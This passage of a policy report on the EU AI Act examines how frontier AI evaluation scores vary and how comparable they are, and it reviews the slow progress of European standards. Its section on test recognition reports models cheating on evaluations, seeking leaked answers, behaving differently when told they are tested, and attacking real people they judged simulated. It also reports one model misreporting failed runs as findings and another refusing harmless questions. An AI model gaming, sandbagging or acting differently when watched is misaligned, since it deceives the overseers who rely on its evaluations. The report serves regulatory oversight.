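Under Appendix 2.2, Larch must not foresee any way Larch 4 could cause the harm that is materially different from the ways Larch 3 could. It must also know of no difference between the two models in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The AI Office can examine these conditions as well as the scores.

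The condition on scores applies to "light-weight" benchmarks that are relevant and at least state of the art. Larch 4's scores on them must all be lower than or equal to Larch 3's, "within a negligible margin of error". Larch may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially raise the risk. Although the benchmarks are light-weight, Larch must run them under Measure 3.2, so the requirements on rigour and elicitation apply.

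Some tolerance is necessary because the condition must hold on every benchmark. Suppose Larch uses five benchmarks, their random errors are independent, and the two models are equally capable. Larch 4 then has roughly an even chance of scoring below Larch 3 on each benchmark, and about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of doing so on all five. Without a tolerance, it would fail the condition about 97% of the time.

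### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose Larch runs both models once on the same 200 hacking tasks, and Larch 3 solves 124 (62%) while Larch 4 solves 128 (64%). Larch 4 may be more capable, or the difference may be due to chance.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for a score's standard error. It treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. The standard error describes how far the score would typically move if the company ran the test again with a different sample.

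| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of Larch 3's score | √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) | 3.4 points |
| Standard error of Larch 4's score | √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 200) | 3.4 points |
| Standard error of the difference, if the scores are independent | √(3.43² + 3.39²) | 4.8 points |
| Standard error of the difference, if the scores are paired with a correlation of 0.5 | √(3.43² + 3.39² − 2 × 0.5 × 3.43 × 3.39) | 3.4 points |
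| 95% interval for the paired difference | 2 ± 1.96 × 3.4 | −4.7 to +8.7 points |

The independent calculation would be right if each model had attempted its own random set of 200 tasks. Larch 4 might then have scored higher because it got easier tasks. When both models attempt the same tasks, Larch can compare their results task by task, which cancels out much of that luck. The correlation measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks.

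A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of a single score. For two models with similar scores, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Larch wouldn't need the assumption because it has both models' results on every task and could calculate the correlation directly.

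With a correlation of 0.5, both models solve about 103 of the tasks and both fail on about 51. Larch 3 alone solves 21, and Larch 4 alone solves 25. The evidence that Larch 4 is better comes only from those 46 tasks. If the models were equally good, Larch 4 would still be the one that solves 25 or more of them about one time in three.

The 2-point gap has an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, so Larch 4 may be anywhere from slightly less capable than Larch 3 to nearly 9 points better. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 2 points, Larch would need about 2,200 tasks. HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has 164. A hacking task also takes much longer to create than a multiple-choice question, because somebody has to build a vulnerable system and check that it works.

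Running each task several times reduces some of the uncertainty and is cheaper than adding new tasks. Part of the error comes from the model's varying answers to the same task, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks. On a benchmark called MATH500, Wang found that when two models are compared, the error from the choice of questions is typically less than half the error from varying answers. If the ratio were exactly half for Larch's tasks, ten runs of each would narrow the interval from about 7 points to about 3.5. Further runs could not bring it below about 3, because the error from the choice of tasks would remain.

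Repeated runs are enough if the only question is how the models do on those particular 200 tasks, because the choice of tasks then doesn't matter. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy and separates it from accuracy across similar questions in general. Appendix 2 refers only to scores on benchmarks, but those scores matter because of the harm a model could do on systems that no test has included.

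The simple formulas can also make a test look more precise than it is, because they assume that the tasks are unrelated. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that taking the grouping into account made the standard error three times as large. If Larch's 200 tasks were ten variations on each of 20 software flaws, and a model that solved one variation always solved the other nine, Larch would have only 20 independent observations. The interval would then be about 21 points either way instead of 7.

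*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. An official who receives a Model Report with an error bar should therefore ask how the company calculated it.

### What counts as negligible?

The Code gives no number for a "negligible margin of error", and Larch could interpret the phrase in several ways. It might decide that Larch 4 passes unless the test shows a statistically significant increase. The 2-point gap is well within the interval, so Larch 4 would pass.

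This would be a bad rule because it rewards tests that are too weak to detect a difference. With only 40 tasks, the paired interval is about 15 points either way, so a model could score 14 points more than the reference and still pass. Larch would therefore have good reason to keep its benchmark small.

Larch could instead choose a gap it considers negligible, say 3 points, and check only whether the reported scores are that close. Larch 4 would pass again, even though the true gap might be 8 points.

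A better method is an equivalence test. Larch would decide before testing how large an increase it could tolerate, say 5 points, and Larch 4 would pass only if the whole 95% interval lay below that limit. On 200 tasks, the top of the interval is 8.7 points, so Larch 4 fails. With the same two scores on 2,200 tasks, the top would be about 4 points and Larch 4 would pass. This rule gives a company that wants the relief a reason to run a larger test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests this way, building on earlier work in which Kaplan fixed the limits in advance.

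JCGM's metrology vocabulary replaces the traditional idea of "staying within the error", a phrase much like the Code's, with "metrological compatibility". Two results are compatible if the gap between them is smaller than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of that gap, so someone has to calculate the uncertainty and choose the multiple. The vocabulary also defines "target measurement uncertainty" as an upper limit on uncertainty, chosen according to how the result will be used. The AI Office could publish both a tolerable gap and a target uncertainty for Appendix 2 without telling companies which tasks to run.

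### Errors that more tasks cannot remove

The calculations so far concern random error. JCGM defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or changes predictably, across repeated measurements. For example, a bathroom scale might show 2 kilograms too much every time.

When Larch compares two models, a systematic error that affects both equally hardly changes the gap between their scores. This would be the case if a faulty grading program rejected 5% of correct solutions from each model. Errors that affect one model more than the other can distort the comparison.

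Elicitation is the most obvious source. Suppose Larch's engineers spent months adjusting the scaffold to Larch 3, then use it unchanged for Larch 4, which works better with a different tool format. Larch 4 scores 64% but would have scored 72% with a scaffold adjusted to it. On 2,200 tasks, Larch would find a gap of 2 points, give or take 2, when the real gap was 10. The larger test would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

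The error can also go the other way. If Larch reuses Larch 3's score from last September and tests Larch 4 with this spring's better scaffold, it will overstate Larch 4's advantage. That mistake creates some extra work for the company but does not let a more dangerous model through.

Training data can also distort the comparison. If solutions to some of the tasks had leaked into Larch 3's training data but not into Larch 4's, Larch 3's score would be too high and Larch 4 would look safer than it should. A newer model may also be better at recognising tests and may deliberately underperform. If both models solve 98% of the tasks, the benchmark can barely show whether one is stronger.

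The glossary also specifies that comparisons of this kind concern a single version of each model, but not which version. If Larch compared a version of Larch 4 that refuses hacking requests with a version of Larch 3 that doesn't, it would mostly be measuring refusals. An assessor should insist on versions with equivalent safeguards, preferably with as few safeguards as possible.

### Does the safety margin solve the problem?

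Appendix 2 requires the developer to account for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model by "incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". This wording can cover systematic errors, since JCGM includes uncertainty from systematic effects in measurement uncertainty and lets people estimate it from experience when they have no statistics.

The negligible margin of error lets Larch 4 score slightly higher than Larch 3, but the safety margin lowers the maximum score allowed. Suppose Larch treats 1 point as negligible and adds a safety margin of 7 points to cover the random error on its 200 tasks. Larch 4 could then score at most 56%. A model with the same ability as Larch 3 would score that low only about one time in 25.

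On this strict reading, the relief is available mainly to models clearly weaker than the reference. That policy would be defensible, but it fits poorly with the term "similarly safe" and with the permission to disregard minor increases. On a looser reading, the safety margin is a matter of judgement, and a company could argue that 1 or 2 points are enough. The text supports either reading, and companies have a reason to prefer the looser one.

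Neither reading helps much with the 8 points that Larch 4 lost to an unsuitable scaffold. A margin can only cover an error whose size the developer has estimated, and Larch doesn't know that this one exists. Larch could find out by running both models with both scaffolds, which is feasible because it owns both models. If a new scaffold added 8 points to Larch 4's score and only 1 to Larch 3's, Larch would know that its original comparison was unfair. The general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation arguably requires a test like this, but Appendix 2 does not mention one.

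A company can compare its own models well, but the comparison needs the same tasks for each model, repeated runs, equal effort on elicitation and a limit fixed in advance. The AI Office could ask for all of these when it reviews a claim that a model is similarly safe.

### Models weaker than one that anyone can download

Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their models against theft, for example by encrypting the parameters and limiting which employees can access them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters are publicly available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

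This rule involves comparisons between companies, since the best downloadable model will usually come from somebody else. The exemption is also vaguer than Appendix 2, because it mentions no benchmarks, tolerance or safety margin and doesn't say which capabilities count. Suppose an open model beats Larch 3 by 8 points on hacking tasks but is 10 points behind on biology. Larch 3 is not inferior in any ordinary sense, and a biological weapons programme might still want to steal it. A company that looked only at an average across many benchmarks could conclude that Larch 3 is inferior.

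The measurement itself is fairly easy, because Larch can download the open model and run it on the same tasks as Larch 3, with the same scaffold and computing budget. It can also fine-tune both models. The AI Office or a university could run the open model too, and so check half of the comparison without Larch's help.

The main difficulty is that Larch benefits if its own model does badly, because weak elicitation could save it the cost of a security programme. Larch must justify similarly safe status in its Model Report, but the Code has no matching rule for this exemption, so the AI Office might have to ask for the evidence. It should do so whenever the gap is small, because once someone has copied poorly protected model parameters, later security measures cannot bring them back.

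The Code lets developers assume that models are alike for one other purpose. If a competitor's "similar model" is involved in a serious incident, Larch may have to update its own Model Report. A similar model is one that a developer assumes, from the information it has, to have materially similar abilities and tendencies. A rough judgement is good enough here, because a mistaken match usually leads only to an unnecessary review.

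### Tiers that each company measures in its own way

Measure 4.1 requires systemic risk tiers to be measurable. Larch can meet that requirement by setting a tier at 70% of its own 40 tasks, but that tier may not be comparable with anyone else's. If Larch and a competitor both report that their models are below the next cyber tier, the AI Office can't tell which model is closer to causing serious harm.

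METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the Code, shows how much freedom companies have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the Code does not prescribe the template's tiers and that the tier descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier. In the August 2025 version, METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank.

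METR defines its tiers for cyberattacks by human working time. A model reaches the first tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The threshold for the second tier is 40 hours. Working time is closer to a common unit than Larch's 70%, because an hour means the same thing at every company.

For chemical and biological weapons, the template depends directly on comparisons between different companies' models. According to the template, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had taken precautions because those models might have reached an equivalent tier. The template then treats any model with "similar performance" on benchmarks of biological risk as having reached the tier too, unless better evidence shows otherwise.

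To apply that rule, Larch would need scores for three models that it doesn't own. If it used the developers' published scores, they would reflect differences in elicitation as well as ability. If it tested the public versions itself, their safeguards might block some of the questions and lower the scores. Larch would then conclude too early that its own model had reached the tier, though that error is on the safe side. And if one of the developers withdrew its model, Larch could no longer rerun the test.

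The eight-hour tier has a similar weakness. Two companies could both report results in hours, but one might time experienced professionals on unfamiliar systems while the other asks its staff to guess how long each task would take. An official could compare the results only if both companies used the same set of timed tasks, or at least chose and timed their human experts in the same way.

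## How much does a score change when the test procedure changes?

Larch scored 55% on 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, 50 rounds per attempt and one scaffold. In experiments that kept the model the same and changed the procedure, scores moved by anything from a fraction of a point to 80 points. A change distorts a comparison when it helps one model more than another, because the ranking then depends on the test designer's choices.

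Scores also vary when the model and test procedure stay the same. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents (models that use tools and work in repeated steps) attempted each task five times under identical conditions, and the same agent frequently succeeded on one run and failed on the next.

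An average score doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. One model might always solve the same 28 of Larch's 40 tasks and never the other 12, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task on any run. Both average 70%, but the first model solves 70% of the tasks five times in a row, and the second only about 17% (0.7⁵).

### Wording and answer format

Test procedure affected scores before models were tested as agents. Stella Biderman and colleagues gave several open models the same school science questions in two formats (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024). In the first, the software compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer. In the second, the prompt listed all the answers with letters beside them, and the software compared the probabilities of the letters. Mistral 7B's score rose from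 about 50% in the first format to 72% in the second, while Falcon 7B's fell from about 40% to 26%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from about 10 points to 46.

One proposed remedy was to use shared software and publish the exact prompts and code. This works well for question sets, where little else can vary. Scores on today's tests can also depend on the tools, the token budget, the language model used as a grader, and whether the tested model detects that it is being tested.

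Wording seems to matter less for the average score of a strong current model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants in which the researchers changed names, reordered clauses or altered the picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times. For the 12 best models, consistency differed by at most 4.5 points between the originals and the variants.

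Results on single questions were far less stable. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three questions together produced 11 in 324. A benchmark that included only that variant would have made nearly every model look incompetent at the task. The researchers kept only variants that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so the experiment probably overstates how often a harmless edit causes a failure.

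Researchers at Princeton University found something similar with agents, which often cope with a real fault, such as a server that stops responding, but fail when someone rephrases the request. Larch can reduce this risk by writing tasks that differ from each other. If it builds all 40 tasks from one template, an unlucky phrase in the template could affect them all.

### Scaffold and tools

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and gave them to five agents, once with web search and once without. The agents could write and run their own programs both times.

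| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The two columns total 177 and 174, so web search made little difference on average. Chandra and colleagues think this is because the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But DeepSeek is six problems ahead of GLM with web search and one behind without it. GLM lost ground with web search largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. The researchers ran each agent only once per condition and attribute these differences to chance, which seems right. A company that publishes a single run has the same problem, and its readers have no second result to compare it with.

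Tools also reduce only some kinds of mistakes. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to reproduce and extend published physics research, compares 209 pairs of answers with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The effect also varied by model. Qwen's calculation errors fell from 50 to 16, but GLM's total errors rose from 61 to 70, partly because it gave final answers to more problems when it had tools. An official therefore can't make one company's score comparable to another's by subtracting a fixed amount for tool use.

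Neither experiment changed only the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek ran in OpenAI's Codex, while Opus 5.5 and GLM ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. *TheoPhysEval* notes that other pairings might do better. The 27 and 21 in the table are each the score of a model and a scaffold together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Several countries run the same test

In late 2024, expert teams from government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first joint testing exercise of the international network of AI institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts that were not in a supplied text, and on its command of several languages. Although the teams were trying to get matching results, small differences in method and in how they optimised the model affected the results. Later exercises covered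 safety tests in about ten languages, then agents, including tests of fraud and cyberattacks.

Those teams were cooperating and had good reason to record their settings and investigate discrepancies. Larch and its competitor don't exchange their prompts, so their results are unlikely to agree more closely than the institutes' did.

Evaluators can easily miss differences in how a model is hosted, because these lie outside their own software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. One might store the parameters with less precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in. Two laboratories using identical tasks, prompts and scaffolds could then get different scores because they are testing slightly different versions of the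 model.

### The budget of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and developers let users choose how much reasoning the model does. Kelly and colleagues varied this setting and kept the questions and the grader the same.

Three models did better with more reasoning effort on the strictest score, which is the share of question families in which a model gives 16 correct answers out of 16 (four tries at each of four questions). Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its maximum, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 8.0% with no reasoning to 44.7% at high effort.

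The effort setting can reverse a ranking. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At low effort, the newer model's score fell by 18 to 20 points, to roughly 73%, while the older model's fell by only 2.5 points, to about 81%. Two competent evaluators who used different effort settings would therefore give an official opposite answers about which model is more reliable.

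The size of the change also depends on the type of task. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort, it lost 42.4 points on maths and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on questions about pictures. Hacking tasks involve long chains of steps, so they are probably closer to the maths questions. If so, Larch's choice of budget affects its cyber score a lot.

A token budget can also be so small that models fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human evaluators can make the same mistake, particularly if they look at the totals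 and never read a failed run.

### Four scores from the same runs

A different scoring rule can change a result even after testing is finished. Kelly and colleagues applied several rules to the same six runs per question, and the choice of rule changed the results for at least two of their models.

| Scoring rule | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 16 tries across a family | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |
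| Average success on a single try | 97.8% | 91.2% | 6.6 points |
| Four successes in four tries at one question | 97.5% | 87.8% | 9.7 points |
| Sixteen successes in 16 tries across a family | 92.4% | 63.0% | 29.4 points |

The five best models in the experiment scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. They averaged 85.8% under the strictest rule, where one failure in 16 runs counts as failing the whole family. Some fall is inevitable under this rule, but scores fall less when the failures are concentrated on a few questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been spread evenly over all its runs, its 97.8% success rate would have given a score of about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions.

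The Code lets Larch choose the rule, and the right choice depends on the risk. A criminal gang can usually try again, so one success in 16 attempts may be all it needs, and the two models score almost the same by that rule. A hospital that relies on a model for routine work needs it to succeed every time, and by that rule GPT-6.2 Astra scores far higher.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which lowered the model's strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Refusals are presumably much more common in tests of hacking or biological weapons, so the effect there could be much larger.

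Epoch AI found different gaps between the same two models on two measures of ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The tasks differed as well as the grading, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring.

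The previous pair of models gave almost the reverse pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Hong and colleagues found that both scored 65% on Epoch's hand-graded tasks. The other pair was level on the index but 17 points apart on these tasks.

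The 65% also depends on a scoring rule, because it is the share of items on the graders' checklist that the model satisfied. Both models would have scored zero if only acceptable whole tasks had counted, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

### Wrong answer keys and wrong graders

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct physics answers as wrong. When they checked with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. With 50 problems, each such error lowers the model's score by 2 points.

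Errors in the answer key distort scores more as models improve. A weak model would fail a hard problem even with a correct key, so the error doesn't change its score, but a strong model loses a point for a right answer. Faulty keys therefore hide differences between the strongest models, including those under Article 55. Finding the faults also requires people who can solve the problems, and there may be few of them.

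Evaluators often use another language model to grade free-text answers. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of these as possibly right, or 0.3% of all runs. That rate is very low, but it was measured after a more thorough clean-up than most benchmarks get. Of 251 question families whose original question most human testers had solved, the researchers had removed 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong keys, grading problems or variants that changed the task. The review also covered only answers marked wrong, so it could not catch wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

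Grading errors distort some measurements more than others. Researchers at Princeton University used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, to measure whether agents could predict which tasks they would get right. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident. Almost every agent's results improved on a subset of tasks without the known errors.

A grader can record a false success even when its answer key is correct. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations, completing tasks by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment. Larch's grader checks only whether the model found the hidden line of text. If an earlier run left that line in a log file, a model that reads the log gets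 full marks without breaking into anything.

### Leaked questions

If Larch 3 solved six of the 40 tasks from memory because their solutions were in its training data, it solved 16 of the other 34, or 47%. The leak would then have raised its score by 8 points, to 55%.

Researchers can measure the effect of leaked test questions by writing new questions that closely match the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Leaks therefore also affect some models' scores more than others, and a developer may not know whether its own model benefits.

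Test developers usually guard against leaks by keeping their questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems, but some contributors had worked on the solutions with AI tools, so the researchers could not rule out a leak. They have since published all 50 problems, which makes the set less useful for testing models trained later.

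Answers can also leak during the test. According to the LessWrong essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to a web-browsing benchmark online and to decrypt the evaluation data. Switching off internet access prevents this, but a test of web browsing requires that access.

### Models that recognise a test

The procedures described so far distort the measurement of what a model does. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

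*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

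An evaluator would find a gap of 46 points between the two models with the extra line in the prompt and 23 points without it. The author calls the work tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The extra line was also far more obvious than most clues in a real test. Fable 5.2 still cheated when peralice gave it a software task with an exploitable flaw and no such trap.

Suppose, though, that Larch 3 behaves this way and recognises Larch's test from its artificial file names. Larch reports a shortcut rate of 7%. The university laboratory repeats the test with the same files, the model recognises it again, and the laboratory also finds a rate of 7%. A thousand more runs would give a very narrow interval around 7%, but customers whose files look ordinary might see 34%. Because each repeat uses the same artificial file names, reproducing the result is no evidence of its external validity.

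Anthropic checked its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, test awareness appeared to shape a real choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of which way the behaviour changed, or by how much, though a regulator would need one. Anthropic did suppress the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and some measures of good behaviour got worse.

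Test awareness does not always make a model behave better. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation a simulation, since evaluators could otherwise explain away any bad result.

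Good results are open to the same dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. Improved training could explain the difference, but so could greater awareness of being tested, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

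Evaluators mostly look for test awareness by reading what a model writes while it reasons, and this method is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't notice one.

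UK AISI has built a partial remedy, software that makes its test environments resemble real use. Apollo Research (2026), a testing organisation, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal activity, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its text. Most of this evidence is about models' behaviour, not their capabilities. A capability score like Larch's 55% would be too low if the model deliberately held back, and these experiments do not show how often models do that.

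### The largest effects and their remedies

The table ranks the procedures by the largest score shift for a single model in the experiments above. The order is rough because the researchers used different models, tasks and scales.

| What changed | Largest shift | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 80 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 98.8% for one success in 16, 18.6% for 16 in 16) | Disclosure |
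| Reasoning budget | 37 points (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | Shared procedure |
| Test recognition | 27 points (Claude Fable 5.2) | Neither |
| Answer format | 22 points (Mistral 7B, 2024) | Shared procedure |
| Web search | 10 points (GLM 5.3, one run per condition) | Shared procedure |
| Leaked questions | 8 points (2024) | Neither |
| Wrong answer key | 2 points per faulty problem in *TheoPhysEval* | Disclosure |

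If developers disclosed the result of every run, an official could remove the largest effect by applying one scoring rule to every developer's results. The name of each developer's rule would show only that two scores aren't comparable, and the five random samples that the Code requires are far too few to recalculate the scores. With the full answers and the answer key, an expert could also find and correct grading errors.

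We can't determine the effects of budgets, formats and tools from documentation alone, such as what Larch 3 would have scored with four times the tokens. To compare it fairly with a competitor, somebody has to run it again under the same conditions. Kelly and colleagues point out that companies count reasoning tokens differently, so even an equal number of tokens may not be an equal budget. Testing each model at several budgets and comparing the curves would be more informative.

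Neither disclosure nor a shared test would solve the problems of leaked questions and models recognising tests. Disclosure doesn't help if the developer doesn't know that its model was trained on the questions or recognised the test. A shared test could make both problems worse, since a test that every company uses is more likely to end up in training data and easier for a model to recognise.

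## Do European technical standards say how to test the most capable models?

European technical standards do not say how to test the most capable models. Two developers' scores are comparable only if their tests use the same token budget, tools, answer format and many other conditions. In EU product law, a harmonised standard normally specifies such conditions. But the standards that European committees are writing under the AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and by early December 2026 the Commission had published no request for a standard on general-purpose models. The high-risk standards still give a good idea of what a standard for the most capable models might contain and how long it would take to write.

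### How a harmonised standard comes about

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the European standardisation organisations, which can accept or refuse it. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which handles electrical technology. The two had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts come from companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups, and join through their national standards body.

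European Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven officials were registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials explain the law to the experts and try to spot problems early.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. They then normally vote on the final text. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only then. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after the citation, and the Commission can then withdraw it.

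The first AI Act standard to get this far is EN 18286, on quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. JTC 21 submitted a draft for enquiry in October 2025. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal approval stage closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. That was nearly three years and five months after the Commission's first request.

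### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made that first request, known as M/593, in May 2023, before the AI Act had become law. In June 2025 it replaced the request with M/613, which follows the final text of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects:

- risk management systems
- governance and quality of datasets
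- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management systems, including monitoring after a product goes on the market
- conformity assessment, which means checking that a system meets the rules

Several of the ten subjects involve testing, but only of high-risk systems. The request's title limits it to such systems, and the subjects correspond to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which set the rules for them. The Commission told the drafters to take particular account of three other chapters, which do not include Chapter V, where Article 55 appears. The request does not use the term "general-purpose".

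The Commission could have asked for both kinds of standard under Article 40. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission was delaying the standards on general-purpose models to test the Code first.

JTC 21 listed no work of its own on testing the most capable models when its secretariat briefed national governments in September 2025. The slides, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), mention standards on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment, datasets, bias and computer vision. The committee is also preparing a report on how its standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes that report as aimed at providers of high-risk systems.

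Without a harmonised standard, the AI Office has no agreed test procedure to hold developers to. The Commission's caution is still easy to defend, because the Code was new and nobody knew which evaluation methods would last.

The high-risk standards could still affect some products that contain Larch 3. If a customer uses it to build software that sorts job applications, the customer will have to show that the software is accurate, robust and secure. Those tests would measure how well the software sorts applications, but would not show whether Larch 3 can break into a hospital's network.

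### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver. In September 2024 they told the Commission that they were far behind. JTC 21's secretariat later gave August 2026 as the new deadline. (The text of the June 2025 request has 31 August 2025, which would have left the drafters about ten weeks.)

The secretariat explained to national governments that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards.

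In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes these measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The target was the last quarter of 2026.

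The working groups and the public can still comment on each draft. But if JTC 21 skips the vote, it addresses the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. So if a consumer group finds a mistake during the enquiry, the standard could still be published with that mistake.

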